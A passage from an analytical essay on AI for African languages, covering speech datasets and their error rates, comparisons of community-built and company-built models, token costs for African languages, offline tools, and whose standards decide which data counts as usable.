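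In a more recent test, on speech, Rajab and colleagues refined MMS, an earlier Meta speech model for more than a thousand languages, using ViXSD, the isiXhosa dataset behind the Esethu licence. ViXSD contains ten hours of eight people reading from a South African government magazine. Refining the model lowered its word error rate from 35.6 to 31.0 per cent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

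That is a useful gain from less than eight hours of training recordings. But the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, and a different pair could have changed the result noticeably. The 4.6-point gain was also the best of three runs with different training times; the others gained 2.1 and 3.5 points. The test speakers were reading from the same magazine, which probably made their sentences easier for the refined model than a phone call would be.

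The gain is weak evidence about the effect of community ownership, because the model would presumably have improved just as much if a Californian company had paid the same eight people to read the same pages. Ownership might matter earlier, when people decide whether to be recorded, but Rajab and colleagues didn't test whether it persuades those who would otherwise refuse.

*Swivuriso* describes a collection 300 times as large, from the University of Pretoria and its partners. Over 2,300 people recorded about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, mostly at home. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, at first had a word error rate of 223 per cent on the Setswana recordings, or more than two errors for every word spoken, because its output included whole passages that nobody had said. Training on Swivuriso cut the rate to 13 per cent for Setswana, and from 190 to 12 per cent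 for Xitsonga.

This required both the company's model and the South African recordings. The researchers also trained Whisper on different amounts of speech to see how much the number of hours mattered.

| Language | Word error rate, 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| isiZulu | 31.7% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Xitsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Tshivenda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% |

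In all four languages, most of the improvement came within the first 150 hours, though Xitsonga kept improving a good deal after that. Each model was trained on its recordings once, so the models with more hours also had more training, which may explain some of the gain. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that ten hours of careful recording are enough, or that every language needs thousands of hours before anything is built.

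Speakers' involvement seems to have improved the contents of the dataset. Small teams wrote at least 2,000 questions in each language, directly in that language instead of translating from English. Other participants read sentences from magazines, government publications and Wikipedia. Whisper's overall error rate was 15.8 per cent on the answers to questions and 18.2 per cent on the read sentences, though people usually expect read speech to be easier to transcribe. In one case, the speaker read part of an English text in isiZulu, and the scoring program counted Whisper's accurate transcription as an error. In Tshivenda, however, the error rate was lower for read sentences (6.7 per cent) than for answers (15.2 per cent).

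Another test compared Swivuriso with NCHLT, an older South African collection of people reading aloud. A version of Whisper trained on NCHLT had an error rate of 14 per cent on NCHLT but 71 per cent on Swivuriso. The version trained on Swivuriso had error rates of 24 per cent on Swivuriso and 29 per cent on NCHLT. The researchers conclude that Swivuriso covers a much wider range of speech. It probably does, but its clips also average over 20 seconds, compared with under five in NCHLT, so the model trained on NCHLT may have done badly on Swivuriso partly because the clips were longer.

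### Who has the best models

Local knowledge alone has not given African laboratories the best models for African languages. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models still perform worse than the closed ones companies sell, and that the gap is widest for African languages. Adelani, one of Masakhane's best-known researchers, co-wrote the paper, so the finding comes from within the community-led movement. To narrow the gap, the team took open models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba and trained them further on 26 billion tokens covering 20 languages. This can considerably improve a model's performance in a language, but it often helps little with mathematics and other difficult tasks, partly because the available text contains so little about them.

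The companies' advantage comes mostly from size. Cross-lingual transfer lets a general model answer questions in Hausa using much of what it learned about medicine or law in English. A community with excellent Hausa text has no comparable supply of Hausa textbooks. Companies also have an advantage of size in speech recognition, where Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers hundreds of languages for which no African group has built a recogniser.

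At least one recent result supports the other side. *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Vambo AI's MORENA beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba up to eight times its size on a language benchmark. MORENA was trained from scratch, not built on a company's existing model. But it has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest models it beat had about 12 billion, which is small by current standards. The result doesn't show that it can beat the best models. Vambo is also a start-up, so its success would show that Africans can build a good model, but not that communities should run the work. MORENA's 12 African languages include Hausa, Kiswahili, Igbo and Afrikaans, and nearly all have millions of speakers.

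Language models still perform worse in African languages than in English, whoever builds them. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues) uses 22 datasets to test models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) found a clear gap and attributes it to differences in how much text each language has. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found that English scored consistently above the African average, and that translation into African languages was the hardest task. That matches Meta's finding that models can often understand a small language without being able to write it. The report tested models from around early 2025, such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, which are several generations old, so its results don't measure the gap for the best models of late 2026. Those newer models are far better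 at almost everything else and have very likely improved in Hausa too.

Companies know about such gaps partly because African researchers measured them. Lelapa AI and its collaborators created AfroBench, which draws on datasets that Masakhane's members had annotated. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* credits recent progress to a mix of projects, including Mozilla's Common Voice, the Lacuna Fund and African Next Voices, and notes that the big translation models now include more African languages. Companies have also helped African researchers. Swivuriso's team sorted its written material with Meta's translation system and OpenAI's GPT-4, and received money from Meta and the Gates Foundation. It would be hard to find many purely community-made or purely corporate tools to compare.

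### Accents, prices and bad connections

An average error rate can hide a system's failures for some speakers. In ViXSD, six of the eight speakers were born in the Eastern Cape, and the two test speakers can't represent the 13 dialects that Rajab and colleagues count. *Swivuriso* includes far more people and shows how many hours came from each province, but doesn't report error rates by dialect. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes commercial voice systems that struggle with the way South Africans speak and take too long to answer. Callers who have to keep repeating an account number may give up on a system even if it did well in laboratory tests.

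Benchmarks also leave out price, which depends largely on the number of tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares the token counts of several models for African languages. The table shows these counts relative to English, so 2.00 means twice as many tokens as English.

| Language | BLOOM | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma 4 (Google) | OpenAI's o200k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.35 |
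| Kiswahili | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Yorùbá | 1.36 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| isiZulu | 2.31 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.59 | 2.26 |
| Amharic | 6.37 | 9.67 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 7.37 |

At the same price per token, an Amharic speaker could pay several times as much as an English speaker, wait longer for the answer and reach the limit on document length sooner. Engineers choose the list of word pieces, so they can improve it. Meta cut the figure for Amharic by two thirds between two versions of Llama. BLOOM, which a large international group of researchers released in 2022, uses fewer tokens for Yorùbá and Kiswahili than any of the company models in the table. Companies can fix this without giving up control, although users who pay the higher price are more likely to demand a fix.

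Many people also need tools that work without a connection. NileAGI, a group that builds for cheap hardware and slow internet, tested eight small open models on 2,569 school questions in Swahili. Size alone did not explain which models did best, so a school with old laptops may not need the biggest model they can run. Outsiders have noticed the demand for offline tools too. Whitehead (2026), in *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*, reports on models that run entirely on phones and laptops. Tether is best known for its cryptocurrency and is not an African language community, but a nurse without a signal may care more about whether the translator works than about who made it.

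### Whether anyone keeps using the tools

The claim that people prefer community-made tools is plausible. Speakers who helped design an app are more likely to have asked for it, and a Hausa farmer may trust a voice that sounds like a neighbour's. But the projects described so far measure error rates, hours of speech, languages covered or members recruited, not how many people open a tool again after the first week. Ghana NLP has a translation app and Lelapa AI has paying customers, which is encouraging, but a released app or a signed contract isn't evidence of regular use. In one of the clearer examples of use, Nigerian health workers transcribe Hausa with a company's system, Meta's recogniser.

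Companies also have an advantage in distribution. A Google keyboard or assistant may already be on a phone when someone buys it, while people have to find and install a community's app. If more people use Google's version, it may be only because they never heard of the other one, so comparing download numbers wouldn't show which tool is better.

A fairer test would compare two transcription tools with similar error rates in similar clinics, one designed with the clinics' staff and one bought ready-made, and count how many nurses were still using each after six months. It should also record why people stopped. Some of the 26 LINGUA Africa winners will test tools in real settings, and their funders could ask them to publish these figures. The figures would be more informative than another benchmark, although high use would not prove that community control caused it, since good training or free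 data could have the same effect.

### Who decides which data is usable

Scores also depend on an earlier decision about what data to collect. In her account of the 2026 conference in Lagos, Nigatu describes the African AI Atlas, a project that Chris Emezue presented there. It searched for African data outside the usual repositories where developers download datasets, such as Hugging Face, and found 7.5 times more. Nigatu doesn't explain whether that means 7.5 times as many datasets, words or hours, so the figure is better evidence that people had been searching too narrowly than of how much training data exists.

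She argues that developers judge data quality largely by Western norms and discard much of what Africans produce in ordinary life. People who collect data with unreliable electricity and slow internet have to improvise, and the data may not be in the expected format. A local radio station's recordings, for example, might have no transcripts, no clear licence and a presenter who switches between Hausa and English. A developer with a standard checklist would leave them out, though many listeners in Kano also switch between the two languages.

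The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues shows why developers need some rules. Without any, the product codes and the mislabelled Kinyarwanda would return. African teams set strict rules too. The Pretoria laboratory threw out about nine million of its 26.6 million raw documents because they were too short. This is sensible for a program that learns from long passages, but it would also remove a proverb or a brief message. Swivuriso's participants had to pass a voice test, an identity check and automatic checks for background noise.

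Rajab and colleagues were more relaxed about noise. They accepted recordings made on laptops and a mobile phone, with children and animals in the background, and found no substantial difference in quality between devices. But when some speakers read numbers aloud in English, as many isiXhosa speakers do, the team asked them to use isiXhosa instead, partly to preserve number words that people are starting to lose. A community might well choose that goal, but it leaves the recogniser with fewer examples of how some of its users will read out a phone number.
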